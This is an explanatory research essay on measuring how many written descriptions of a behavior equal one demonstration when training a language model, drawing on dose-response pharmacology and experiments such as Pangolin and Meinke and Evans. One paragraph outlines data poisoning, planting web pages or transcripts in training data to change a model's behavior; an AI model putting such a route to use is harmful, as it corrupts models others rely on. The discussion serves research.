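# How many descriptions equal one demonstration when training a behavior into a language model

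## Descriptions, demonstrations and the missing measurement

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Two kinds of training text can shape the model's later behavior. One contains examples of the behavior, such as a chat transcript in which the assistant answers politely. The other only describes the behavior, such as a news article reporting that an assistant is polite. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) calls the first kind demonstrations and the second descriptions. Researchers have so far only partly answered the question of how many descriptions equal one demonstration.

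### A chatbot that answers in German

Pangolin is a fictional chatbot that replies in German to every question. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented it for an experiment in *Taken out of context*. It is a good example because its behavior is harmless and easy to check.

A demonstration of Pangolin's behavior is a transcript in which the assistant answers an English question in German. In an invented sample, a user asks in English what time the library closes, and the assistant's whole reply is "Die Bibliothek schließt heute um 18 Uhr." The transcript doesn't include the rule that the assistant is following. A description states the rule, as in this invented line from a trade magazine, which contains no German: "Visitors to the stand were puzzled by Pangolin, which replies in German even when the question is in English."

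A document can also both describe a behavior and demonstrate it, as the magazine article would if it quoted one of Pangolin's German replies. Berglund and colleagues checked their descriptions by hand to keep such examples out. Other researchers have allowed them, so their results are hard to interpret as evidence about descriptions alone.

### What training does with each kind

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written for other purposes. The model sees most descriptions of AI systems during this stage. Developers then fine-tune it on far less text, which they choose carefully and which often consists of chat transcripts. This second stage includes most of the demonstrations.

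Suppose a developer fine-tunes on the library transcript. Given the English question, the model assigns probabilities to possible first words of a reply. "The" is likely and "Die" is not. The training loss rises as the probability of the correct token falls, and developers commonly compute it on the assistant's reply alone. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which makes "Die" more probable after that question, "Bibliothek" more probable after "Die", and so on to the end of the reply. The step acts directly on the output the developer wants, in the kind of situation where the developer wants it. How far the change spreads remains an open question. It could reach only questions about libraries, all questions in English, or every conversation the model has.

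Training on the magazine line uses the same arithmetic with a different target. It makes "German" more probable after "Pangolin, which replies in", which changes what the model would write *about* Pangolin. It does not directly raise the probability of "Die" as the first word of an answer to an English question. For the behavior to appear, the model has to meet a prompt that casts it as Pangolin, draw on the statement even though the prompt does not contain it, and act on it. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, in contrast to in-context learning, where the prompt contains the instruction or the examples.

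Their experiment shows that the model does have to do this extra work. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights, on one-sentence descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, each with its own task. After training on 300 identical copies of each sentence, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% before fine-tuning, a difference they put down to noise in the scoring. Training on 300 different paraphrases of each sentence raised accuracy to 17%. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best result was 9%. Models also learned to recite a description more easily than to follow it, and the gap was widest in the small ones. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and accuracy rose with model size, so we can't use the 17% to predict how well a current system would do, but that system would still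 have to recall the description and then act on it.

When the reasoning happens is unclear. Meinke and Evans suggest that the model may retrieve the stated fact while answering, or may already have derived the consequence during training.

The finding about paraphrases explains why synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the usual method for training a model on many descriptions, uses varied documents. A developer writes a short specification of some fact, has other models turn it into thousands of varied documents that take the fact for granted, and trains the target model on them as ordinary text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents spanning 36 subject areas and 68 formats, including incident reports, job descriptions and oral histories. They trained the model on these documents after pretraining and before teaching it to chat, a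 stage called midtraining.

The comparison between descriptions and demonstrations also matters for data poisoning, an attack in which someone places material in a training set to change what the trained model does. Someone who wanted a model to answer in German could publish web pages saying that it does and hope they end up in the pretraining data. Slipping transcripts into a developer's fine-tuning set would affect the behavior more directly, but outsiders usually have less access to that set. Which route is easier depends partly on how many pages have the same effect as one transcript.

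### The two missing quantities

The exchange rate is the number of descriptions that produce the same effect as one demonstration, at a stated level of effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers half of all test questions in German after training on either 2,000 descriptions of Pangolin or 40 demonstrations. The exchange rate at the 50% level would be 50 descriptions to one demonstration. At the 90% level it might be 500, or there might be no rate at all if descriptions alone never got the model to 90%.

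The other unknown is whether training on descriptions and demonstrations together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and if so, how much larger. The combined effect is additive if it roughly equals that sum and superadditive if it is larger.

Many studies show that each method works, but neither number can be calculated from those results. A successful run gives one point on a dose-response curve, which plots the strength of the behavior against the amount of training data. Finding an exchange rate requires a curve for descriptions and a curve for demonstrations, to compare the doses that produce equally strong behavior. For example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, instilled the same 14 behaviors with either 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents, but the ratio of 13 to 1 reflects only how much data they decided to make. A smaller set of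 documents might have worked as well. Separate successes with each method also can't show the effect of a mixture, because that requires training a model on both.

### The nearest studies

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares SDF with training on conversations, but it doesn't settle the question because the conversations and documents taught different things. Conversations expressing liberal or conservative opinions shifted the model's answers to political questions, though less so for questions further from the training topics. They also affected its behavior on a separate test of gender bias. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of the model's answers on those subjects but not its behavior on later tasks. The paper concludes that stated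 preferences carry over into action more readily than facts implanted through documents.

That may well be true, but the two methods were also used to teach different things. Political identity affects answers to many questions, and a model may already know a lot about how conservatives and liberals talk. Overdiagnosis is a narrower subject. The results could differ because of the method, the subject or both, and the design doesn't separate them. A cleaner test would train one model on conversations and another on documents, with the same opinions in both.

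Holding the content fixed creates another problem when the content is a belief, because an assistant that asserts a false fact in a chat is stating it, much as a document would. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models the same false facts through documents and through synthetic chats. The chats worked as well as the documents, provided that training covered both the user's and the assistant's words, but this mostly compares two formats. The distinction is sharper with Pangolin, because saying that one answers in German is different from answering in German.

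Meinke and Evans trained one model on descriptions and demonstrations together. The demonstrations showed an assistant refusing to give medical advice, while the descriptions said it should advise on certain body parts missing from the demonstrations. Adding the descriptions had a small but statistically clear effect on the model's preference between refusing and advising, equivalent to raising the chance of advice from 1% to 3%. This shows that descriptions have some effect even against opposing demonstrations. It doesn't establish how many descriptions equal one demonstration, because the amounts of text were fixed and the two kinds promoted opposite behaviors.

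Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, asked almost the same question about prompts, where no weights change. They define a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations a predictor would need to be as accurate without it. For an ideal predictor on a simple numerical task, a precise and trustworthy description was worth about 106 demonstrations. When there was a one-in-ten chance that the description belonged to some other task, its value fell to 4.7. It rose to 83.5 when the prompt also included 100 demonstrations, which gave the predictor evidence about whether to trust the description. These figures don't transfer to training, where a model must absorb a description before it can use it, but their variation makes it doubtful that a single exchange rate exists.

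Baines and colleagues came closest to this measurement in training itself, varying both doses for one behavior. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages either by following a rulebook called the Charter, regardless of price, or by choosing the cheapest crew. Every model was trained on 8,192 example assignments. In most conditions, nearly all the examples were ambiguous: both rules led to the same choice. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, made the Charter choice on test cases where the rules led to different choices. The document dose includes repeats, since the model was trained on each document four times.

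| Documents about Charter-following clerks | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples clearly follow the Charter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 65% |
| 1 million tokens | 18% | 79% |
| 5 million tokens | 39% | 72% |
| 19 million tokens | 49% | 85% |
| 50 million tokens | 65% | 88% |

The largest dose of documents, with no clear demonstrations, happened to give the same 65% as 164 clear demonstrations with no documents. The 50 million tokens in that dose came from roughly 12,500 different documents of about 1,000 tokens each, so the table implies about 76 documents per demonstration at that level.

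That figure is unreliable. About half the documents included worked examples of a clerk applying the Charter, so they were not pure descriptions. When Baines and colleagues replaced those with purely descriptive documents, at the same dose of 50 million tokens, the model chose by the Charter only 37% of the time. Matching the 164 demonstrations would therefore take more than 12,500 pure descriptions, if any number would be enough, and they tested no other dose. Each result also comes from a single training run. Demonstrations alone gave 65% in this comparison, but between 70% and 73% in three models trained on other amounts of unrelated text. The match also does not hold across models. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, 190 million tokens of documents gave 75% and the 164 demonstrations gave 85%, while in the larger GLM-4.5-Air the documents gave 90% and the demonstrations 77%.

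In the same table, documents alone and demonstrations alone each added 43 points to the 22% baseline. Simple addition would predict an impossible 108% for the two together, so deciding whether the observed 88% is a shortfall or a surplus requires a better rule for combining their effects. In a separate experiment on six models, using a single amount of each kind of data, Baines and colleagues tested for an effect beyond simple addition. They found a clear effect in six of twelve comparisons, a marginal effect in one and none in the other five.

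A few preprint searches up to December 2026 found no study that varies both the amount of pure description and the amount of demonstration for the same behavior. The searches did not cover blogs or forums, and such a study may still exist.

Without that measurement, the existing evidence is consistent with three views. The first is that a demonstration is worth many descriptions because it trains the wanted output directly. The second is that descriptions can match or outdo demonstrations, especially in situations unlike any in the training data, because a stated rule can cover cases that no example showed. The third is that the two work best together because descriptions state the principle that demonstrations leave out.

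## How to define an exchange rate and a combined effect

Pharmacologists have compared the strengths of different substances for about a century, and their definitions apply to training data with few changes. The dose is the number of documents or transcripts, and the effect is the share of test situations in which the model shows the behavior.

### Reading a rate off two curves

Suppose a researcher trains several copies of a model on different numbers of demonstrations of Pangolin's German replies, trains other copies on different numbers of descriptions, and asks every copy the same English questions. The results give her a dose-response curve for each kind of data. To find the exchange rate, she chooses an effect, say 40% German answers, draws a horizontal line at that height and notes the dose at which it crosses each curve. If m(x) demonstrations alone give the effect x, and n(x) descriptions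 alone give the same effect, the exchange rate is

R(x) = n(x) / m(x)

On a logarithmic dose axis, where each step to the right multiplies the dose by the same factor, the horizontal distance between the curves represents this ratio.

In an invented example, a model starts out never answering in German, m demonstrations give an effect of m/(m + 300), and n descriptions give 0.8n/(n + 6000). The effect of demonstrations reaches 50% at 300 demonstrations and approaches 100% as more are added, while the effect of descriptions levels off at 80%. Solving each formula for the dose that gives effect x yields m(x) = 300x/(1 − x) and n(x) = 6000x/(0.8 − x), so R(x) = 20(1 − x)/(0.8 − x).

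| Effect (invented) | Demonstrations needed | Descriptions needed | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 | 2,000 | 27 |
| 40% | 200 | 6,000 | 30 |
| 60% | 450 | 18,000 | 40 |
| 70% | 700 | 42,000 | 60 |
| 80% | 1,200 | no number is enough | none |

The exchange rate rises because descriptions reach their ceiling before demonstrations do, and it is undefined at 80% and above. A developer who measured the rate only at 40% and used it to plan for 70% would prepare half as many documents as needed.

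These figures all compare whole doses, starting from an untrained model. If a model already answers 60% of questions in German, the value of the *next* demonstration depends on the slopes of the curves at 60%. In the example, one more demonstration at that point adds as much as about 64 more descriptions, although the exchange rate at 60% is 40. Both numbers are correct, so a report has to make clear which one it gives.

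Small errors in the measured effect also matter more near a ceiling. If the researcher misjudges the effect of the descriptions by two percentage points at the 40% level, her estimate of the rate could be anywhere from 27 to 33. At the 70% level, the same error could put it anywhere from 49 to 77, because the curve for descriptions is almost flat there and a slight change in the effect corresponds to a large change in the number of descriptions.

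The exchange rate should compare the doses at which both curves reach the same rate of German answers, not the doses at which each reaches half of its own maximum. The half-maximum doses are 300 demonstrations and 6,000 descriptions, a ratio of 20, but the demonstrations produce German answers 50% of the time at that dose and the descriptions only 40%. When both produce German answers 50% of the time, the ratio is 33. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, which describes a widely used statistics package, recommends fixing the level on the full scale from 0 to 1 when the outcome is yes or no, as it is here.

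### Earlier rates measured in training examples

Le Scao and Rush (2021) used this horizontal comparison in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, on classification tasks in two ways. One version learned from labelled examples through a generic output layer. The other received each example inside a prompt, such as a passage and a question followed by a blank to fill with a word that stood for yes or no. They trained both versions on increasing numbers of examples, from 10 to the full dataset, with four runs at each point and 1,892 runs in all.

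They then measured the area between the curves within the band of accuracies that both covered, and divided it by the height of the band. This gives the average horizontal gap, in examples. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth 3,506 examples, give or take 536. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was worth 752. On WiC, a task about word meanings, the value was minus 424, so the version with the prompt needed more data than the one without.

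This measure is a difference in doses rather than a ratio, because a prompt is either present or absent. It also averages over many levels of accuracy, so it depends on how much weight each level gets. When Le Scao and Rush gave more weight to gains near the top of the curve, the prompt's value rose on MNLI and fell on BoolQ. An exchange rate at a single stated level avoids this problem, because rescaling accuracy doesn't change which doses reach the same level.

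In one control, they replaced the meaningful answer words, such as "yes" and "no", with random first names, so the model had to learn from the examples what each name stood for. The prompt was still worth 3,355 examples on MNLI, but only 12 on CB, a small dataset where the ordinary prompt was worth 90. Most of the benefit on MNLI therefore came from something other than the meaning of the answer words.

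A successor study, *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?* (2022), estimated how many examples one extra instruction can replace. Puri, Mishra and colleagues trained a small model, BART-base, on several rewordings of each task's instructions, using 5% of the available examples. They looked up how many examples a model with a single wording would need to do equally well, then divided the additional examples by the number of rewordings. They arrived at about 200 examples per additional instruction, but individual figures ranged from 58 to 460, depending on the training setup and the starting amount of data. When they started from 10% of the examples instead of 5%, the value rose from 152 to 280 in tests on unfamiliar tasks and fell from 94 to 58 in a model trained on eight tasks together. The overall figure averages over this kind of variation, which a rate at a stated level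 would show.

Both studies leave the prompt or instruction in the model's input during testing, so they measure the value of text the model can read while it answers. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin has to recall them instead.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, came closer by measuring the value of earlier training. They trained models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model they asked how much additional Python a model of the same size, trained on nothing else, would have needed to predict Python equally well. They called this quantity the effective data transferred, and found that it followed

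D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For pretraining on English, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Because α is well below 1, the benefit of pretraining grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data. D_T/D_F is roughly the factor by which pretraining multiplies the Python data, and by this formula, using ten times as much Python cuts that factor to less than a sixth of its value.

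The formula fits only when Python data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of the amount the model needs to reach 99% of its best possible performance. With plentiful data, the curves almost overlapped, and small differences in performance produced large differences in the estimate. Pretraining harmed some small models, which never caught up with those trained from scratch, so its effect on them could not be expressed as a positive amount of Python data.

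Their formula doesn't show how many characters of English equal one character of Python, because they didn't vary the amount of English. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a 2024 follow-up, varies both the pretraining steps and the fine-tuning data, and models the test loss directly as a function of the two. That approach suits descriptions and demonstrations well. A function that gives the effect of every pair of doses covers every mixture, and it also gives the exchange rate, which comes from comparing the effects of descriptions alone with those of demonstrations alone.

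### When a single rate is enough

A bioassay measures the strength of a sample by the biological response it produces. Laboratories often report the result as a relative potency, the ratio of the doses of a sample and a reference standard that have equal effects. In *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues (2019) state that this ratio is the same at every effect level only if the two dose-response curves are identical except for a rescaling of the dose. The curves must therefore have the same maximum and the same steepness. On a logarithmic dose axis they are then parallel, meaning that one is the other shifted sideways. In the invented example, the exchange rate varies only because descriptions have a lower ceiling. If descriptions could reach 100%, following n/(n + 6000), the rate would be 20 at every level.

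Sinzger and colleagues call the parallel case central but rare. *Data-Driven Method to Estimate Nonlinear Chemical Equivalence* likewise treats unequal slopes as more likely, and concludes that anyone giving a linear conversion between two chemicals has to specify the point on the curve where it applies.

Some laboratories therefore check the curves before they report a ratio. In the study that established an international standard for antibodies against typhoid, the analysts reported a relative potency only if the ratio of the slopes was between 0.80 and 1.25. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, which concerns a whooping cough vaccine, also compares the curves' upper limits, but with provisional margins as wide as 0.50 to 2.00. The invented curves would pass this second check if the researcher estimated them precisely, because their slopes are equal and the ratio of their upper limits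 is 0.8. Yet their exchange rate rises from 25 at the smallest effects to 60 at the 70% level, and then increases without limit. For training data, reporting the rate at several levels is safer than passing a loose test and reporting one number.

In a study of sediment from the Elbe estuary, most extracts produced no more than a quarter of the maximum response to the reference dioxin, so the environmental chemists measured potency by the dose that gave 25% of that maximum. A researcher whose descriptions never produce the behavior more than 25% of the time could likewise compare how many descriptions and how many demonstrations it takes to reach that rate, provided she did not extend the result to higher rates.

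A similar issue arises when AI researchers state how much computing power a better training method saves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes methods that shift the line relating capability to the logarithm of computing power, which give the same gain at every scale, from methods that change its slope, whose gain depends on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), efficiency has improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the largest scale but by far less for small developers, and the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. An exchange rate from a cheap experiment with small doses could similarly mislead if applied to larger ones.

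### Predicting the effect of a mixture

Suppose the researcher trains a model on 100 demonstrations and 3,000 descriptions together. On the invented curves, the demonstrations alone give 25% and the descriptions alone give 26.7%, so the obvious prediction for the mixture is the sum, about 52%.

Simple addition fails even when both parts of a mixture are the same thing. One hundred demonstrations give 25%, so adding would predict 50% for 200, but the curve gives 40%. Addition would therefore suggest that demonstrations interfere with one another, when the curve is only flattening. Kifer, Jakšić and Šegvić Klarić (2020), in *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations*, describe the same mistake with ochratoxin A, a poison made by fungi. Adding the effects of two 5 micromolar doses predicts that about 20% of cells will survive, but a single 10 micromolar dose leaves about 50% alive, so the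 toxin would seem to counteract itself. They note that 52 of the 83 studies in an earlier review of such mixtures had used simple addition.

**Loewe additivity**, which the pharmacologist Siegfried Loewe developed in the 1920s, adds doses instead of effects. It treats the two kinds of data as interchangeable at the exchange rate for the effect in question. A mixture of m demonstrations and n descriptions should then produce the effect x for which

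m / m(x) + n / n(x) = 1

In the example, reaching 40% takes either 200 demonstrations or 6,000 descriptions. The mixture contains half of each dose, which together make one full dose, so the prediction is also 40%.

An isobole is the line joining all mixtures with the same effect on a graph of demonstrations against descriptions. Under Loewe additivity it is straight, and the isobole for 40% runs from 200 demonstrations to 6,000 descriptions. If a mixture below that line also reaches 40%, it needs less data than expected.

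The combination index expresses the same comparison as a number. It is the left-hand side of Loewe's equation, calculated at the effect the researcher observed. Suppose the mixture of 100 demonstrations and 3,000 descriptions gives 55%. Reaching 55% with one kind of data would take 367 demonstrations or 13,200 descriptions, so the index is 100/367 + 3,000/13,200, or 0.5. The mixture has achieved the effect with half the data that Loewe additivity requires. A mixture is superadditive if its index is below 1 and subadditive if it is above 1.

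**Bliss independence** works with effects, which it treats as probabilities. Chester Bliss proposed it in 1939 for poisons that kill in different ways. An animal survives both only if it survives each, so the two chances of survival multiply. For the German answers, let E₁ and E₂ be the effects of the two kinds of data alone. The prediction is

E = 1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂) = E₁ + E₂ − E₁E₂

The chance that neither kind produces a German answer is 0.75 × 0.733, or 0.55, so the prediction is 45%.

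If the researcher observes 43%, the mixture is superadditive by Loewe's rule, with a combination index of 0.87, but subadditive by Bliss's. Which rule sets the higher standard depends on the shape of the dose-response curves. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* simulates mixtures that follow Loewe additivity exactly. Under Bliss's rule, they look antagonistic when the curves are shallow, as in this example, and synergistic when the curves are steep. A steep curve could arise in training if a few demonstrations did almost nothing and a larger number suddenly established the behavior. Two small doses would then do more together than Bliss's rule predicts, even if both consisted of demonstrations.

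### Matching the rule to the mechanism

The two rules rest on different assumptions about how the parts of a mixture work. In *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) found from the original papers that Loewe was considering drugs that act at the same site, while Bliss was considering drugs that act at different sites. They conclude that the rules complement each other, although later writers often present them as rivals. Bliss independence can show an interaction between a drug and itself, which critics consider a flaw, but that combination violates the rule's assumption.

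For Pangolin, Loewe additivity makes sense if a description acts as a weak demonstration. Both kinds of data might strengthen a single tendency to reply in German, with many descriptions needed to strengthen it as much as one transcript does. Bliss independence makes sense if the model can produce a German answer in two separate ways, either of which is enough. Demonstrations might establish a habit that operates on 25% of questions, while descriptions might let the model recall the rule on 26.7%.

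Besides separate routes, Bliss's calculation assumes that success by one route doesn't change the chance of success by the other. If both routes work on the same easy questions, descriptions would add almost nothing to demonstrations, and the mixture would score about 27%, the larger of the two separate effects. If they work on entirely different questions, because the demonstrations all concern libraries and the descriptions help only elsewhere, the mixture would score 52%, and simple addition would be correct.

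| How the two kinds of data work (invented example) | Predicted effect of the mixture |
|---|---|
| Separate routes, succeeding on the same questions | 27% |
| Interchangeable doses (Loewe) | 40% |
| Separate routes, succeeding independently (Bliss) | 45% |
| Separate routes, never succeeding on the same question | 52% |

A researcher can partly check this by comparing which questions each separately trained model answers in German. If the two sets overlap much more than by chance, 45% is too high a standard for independent routes.

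When the curves aren't parallel, Loewe additivity can give two different results for the same mixture, depending on which kind of dose the researcher converts into the other. If the doses were interchangeable, this choice wouldn't matter. On the invented curves, 3,000 descriptions have the same effect as 109 demonstrations, and adding those 109 to the 100 already in the mixture gives 41%. Converting the 100 demonstrations into 2,727 descriptions instead gives 39%. Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2018), in *Additive Dose Response Models*, prove that the two conversions always agree only if equivalent doses stay in a fixed proportion, that is, if the curves are parallel. In two collections of drug tests that other scientists had classified as free of interactions, they found that most pairs violated this condition.

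The two-point gap is harmless here, but the ceiling on what descriptions alone can achieve causes more trouble. With 2,000 demonstrations and 3,000 descriptions, the demonstrations alone give 87%, which no number of descriptions can match, so Loewe's equation has no solution. One published remedy drops the weaker component from the equation. The prediction then stays at 87%, and any improvement would count as superadditive. Converting the descriptions into 109 demonstrations still works and predicts 88%, while Bliss independence predicts 90%. A test of whether descriptions help an already well-trained model would have to distinguish between predictions only a few points apart.

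Since nobody knows which mechanism operates in language models, a claim of superadditivity is most convincing when the mixture's result exceeds both predictions. For the smaller mixture, a result of 55% would pass that test and 43% would not. A study of antiseptic and antibiotic combinations evaluated them under several models, following earlier advice.

### Probability or log-odds

Every rule that combines effects directly also depends on the scale used to measure them, such as probability or log-odds. The odds of a behavior are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Going from 50% to 51% barely changes the odds, while going from 98% to 99% about doubles them. Log-odds suit language models because a model computes a score for each candidate token, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds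 between the two tokens. Training that raises one score by a fixed amount therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability.

Suppose a model answers 10% of questions in German before any relevant training, 30% after training on descriptions, 30% after training on demonstrations, and 55% after both. Measured in percentage points, each kind of training adds 20, so the expected total is 50% and the mixture exceeds it. Measured in odds, each kind multiplies the starting value by about 3.9, so the expected total is 62% and the mixture falls short. Standard logistic regression tests for interactions on the log-odds scale, so a researcher who uses it has adopted the odds standard, perhaps without intending to.

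Loewe additivity gives the same answer whether results are measured in probability or log-odds, because it depends only on which doses reach the same result, and doses that match on one scale also match on the other. This is a strong argument for using it, but it requires both dose-response curves, whereas the other methods need only the effects of the particular doses in the mixture.

In the trading-clerk experiment by Baines and colleagues, the choice of rule determines whether the combined effect counts as superadditive or subadditive. The largest dose of documents and the 164 clear demonstrations each raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%, and the two together raised them to 88%. The untreated model did not follow the Charter in 78% of cases, and each kind of data alone cut that share to 35%, a reduction by a factor of about 2.2. Bliss independence applies this reduction twice, which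 leaves 16%, so it predicts 84% Charter choices and the observed 88% is superadditive. On the log-odds scale, each kind multiplied the odds by 6.6, which predicts 92% for the two together and makes 88% subadditive. Loewe's rule would need the effects of larger doses of each kind alone, which their table does not include.

Even the surplus over Bliss independence depends on which demonstrations-only run is used. In another run, demonstrations alone reached 73%, which raises the Bliss prediction to 88%, the same rate the mixture achieved.

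## The view that one demonstration is worth many descriptions

The case for demonstrations starts from the extra steps a description requires. To answer in German after training on text *about* Pangolin, a model has to recall the description, apply it to the conversation, and follow it despite a strong habit of replying in the user's language. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model succeeds at these steps 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, independently. It then answers in German 22% of the time. More descriptions might make recall perfect, but a sentence about German answers does little to train a model to produce one, so the total would rise only to 28%. If descriptions work like this, it takes many of them to match one demonstration at low levels of the behavior, and no number is enough at high levels.

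The best evidence for this view is the trading-clerk experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which about 12,500 pure descriptions had a much weaker effect than 164 clear demonstrations. But the experiment tested only one dose for one behavior, so the view also relies on older experiments.

### Refusals against written exceptions

In 2023, Meinke and Evans compared demonstrations with descriptions. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on questions about things that had gone wrong, each paired with an assistant's answer. If the question was about a body part, such as an infected ear, the assistant declined in a sentence beginning with "Sorry". If it was about an object, such as a broken chair, the assistant gave advice beginning with "Sure". They started with 16 body parts and 16 objects and randomly set aside four of each, which left 24 demonstrations,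 one per item.

The descriptions covered the eight held-out items, four body parts and four objects. GPT-4 wrote 200 phrasings of the statement that chatbots should answer questions about a given topic, and 200 of the statement that they should refuse. The descriptions called for advice on two of the body parts and two of the objects, and for refusal on the other four items. Half of the descriptions therefore contradicted the pattern in the demonstrations, and half agreed with it.

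To isolate what the descriptions added, Meinke and Evans compared a model trained on both kinds of data with one trained on the demonstrations alone. Their measure, the direction-adjusted effect, is the change in the log-odds of advice:

DAE = s × [log(p_both(advice) / p_both(refusal)) − log(p_demo(advice) / p_demo(refusal))]

Here p_both and p_demo are the probabilities that the two models give to "Sure" and "Sorry" as the first word of the answer. The sign s is +1 if the descriptions of that item specified advice and −1 if they specified refusal, so a positive result always means the model moved in the described direction. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and an increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

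Over 20 runs, each with newly chosen items, the average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. Another version added 200 descriptions that correctly stated what the demonstrations showed, as evidence that descriptions could be trusted. The effect in that version was 0.42 nats, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.78. The intervals overlap too much to show whether the confirming descriptions made any difference.

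Meinke and Evans miscalculate when they equate an increase of 0.58 nats with a rise from 1% to 3% in the chance of advice. That increase multiplies the odds by 1.79, which takes 1% to about 1.8%. Even the top of the confidence interval would give only 2.5%, and reaching 3% would take 1.12 nats. The published percentages therefore overstate the descriptions' effect.

Percentages also exaggerate the weakness, though, since the same 0.58 nats would take a 50% chance to 64%.

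Measuring both influences in nats avoids this problem. The models trained only on demonstrations chose the right opening word for 95% of the unseen items. Their median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts, a gap of roughly 6.7 nats if the remaining probability went to "Sorry". The descriptions shifted the answers by less than a tenth of that gap. If each of the eight items received all 200 phrasings, the training set held 1,600 descriptions and 24 demonstrations.

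The 24 demonstrations may not account for all of this large gap in their favor. Llama-2 7B Chat had already been through safety training, which could have made it more cautious with medical questions than with questions about broken chairs. The comparison includes no measurement from before the demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much of the gap they caused.

### Teachers, countries and model size

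Meinke and Evans used a second task to compare models of very different sizes. Each of 300 demonstrations was a short profile of a teacher from a named country. In half of the training sets, 80% of European teachers and 20% of African teachers were men, and in the other half the proportions were reversed. The descriptions covered six countries per run that appeared in no demonstration, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia. In 200 paraphrases, they stated that almost all teachers were men in one country of each pair and women in the other.

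The table gives the average effect in nats. The last column converts the effect of the descriptions alone into percentages, for a model that would otherwise give the described gender a 20% chance.

| Model | Descriptions added | Confirming descriptions added too | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.61 | 25% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.56 | 23% |
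| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.50 | 26% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 1.61 | 52% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 1.12 | 40% |

In the countries where the two kinds of data disagreed, a model that followed the demonstrations completely would stay at 20%, and one that followed the descriptions would reach about 90%. Measured in log-odds, the smaller Llama-2 model moved somewhat less than halfway from 20% to about 90%, and the largest GPT-3 model moved about a seventh of the way. The effect of the descriptions on the Llama-2 models was far from negligible, so "small" is a poor summary of the results as a whole.

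Model size changed the effect less than Meinke and Evans had expected. The largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the effect was less than twice as large, and it was smaller in the larger Llama-2 model than in the smaller one. Berglund and colleagues had found that bigger models were better at following descriptions of chatbots. Both findings can be true, since a bigger model may learn more from both descriptions and demonstrations, leaving the balance between them about the same. Over four runs each, the effect was 0.46 nats in davinci-002, a later replacement for the largest GPT-3 model, and 0.69 nats in the original, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a decline.

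Some of the effect could have come from mere association, because a description that puts "female" near "Italy" might make the word more likely whenever Italy comes up. Meinke and Evans tried several ways of ruling this out:

- When they replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with words such as "men" and "women", the effect was 0.35 nats in the largest GPT-3 model and 1.06 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.
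- When they described countries but asked about teachers from the capital city, the effects were 0.31 and 0.35.
- When they described only large cities and asked about the country, the effects were 0.22 and 0.45.
- When the profile began with a name, so that the Llama-2 model had to settle on a gender before writing the word for it, the effect was 0.87.

The models were evidently using the meaning of the descriptions. But an extra inference between city and country removed more than two-thirds of the effect in the Llama-2 model, as the step-by-step account of descriptions predicts. Demonstrations might also be weakened by the extra inference, but the measure can't show this because it subtracts the demonstration-trained model's answer.

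The remaining experiments used weather reports and the largest GPT-3 model. In the demonstrations, the chance of rain rose steadily through the year, and descriptions labeled one of two missing months, November and December, sunny and the other rainy. The effect was 0.34 nats, enough to move a 20% chance to 26%. It was 0.33 nats when the demonstrations alternated between rainy and sunny months. When they alternated between rainy and sunny years, it fell to −0.01 nats, although with four runs an effect of 0.2 can't be ruled out.

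The models had extended the alternating pattern to unseen years but not to unseen months, so descriptions may have more influence where demonstrations leave the answer open. The refusal task is evidence against a strict version of this idea, because the demonstrations generalized well in that task and the descriptions still had a measurable effect.

### Why a contest gives no exchange rate

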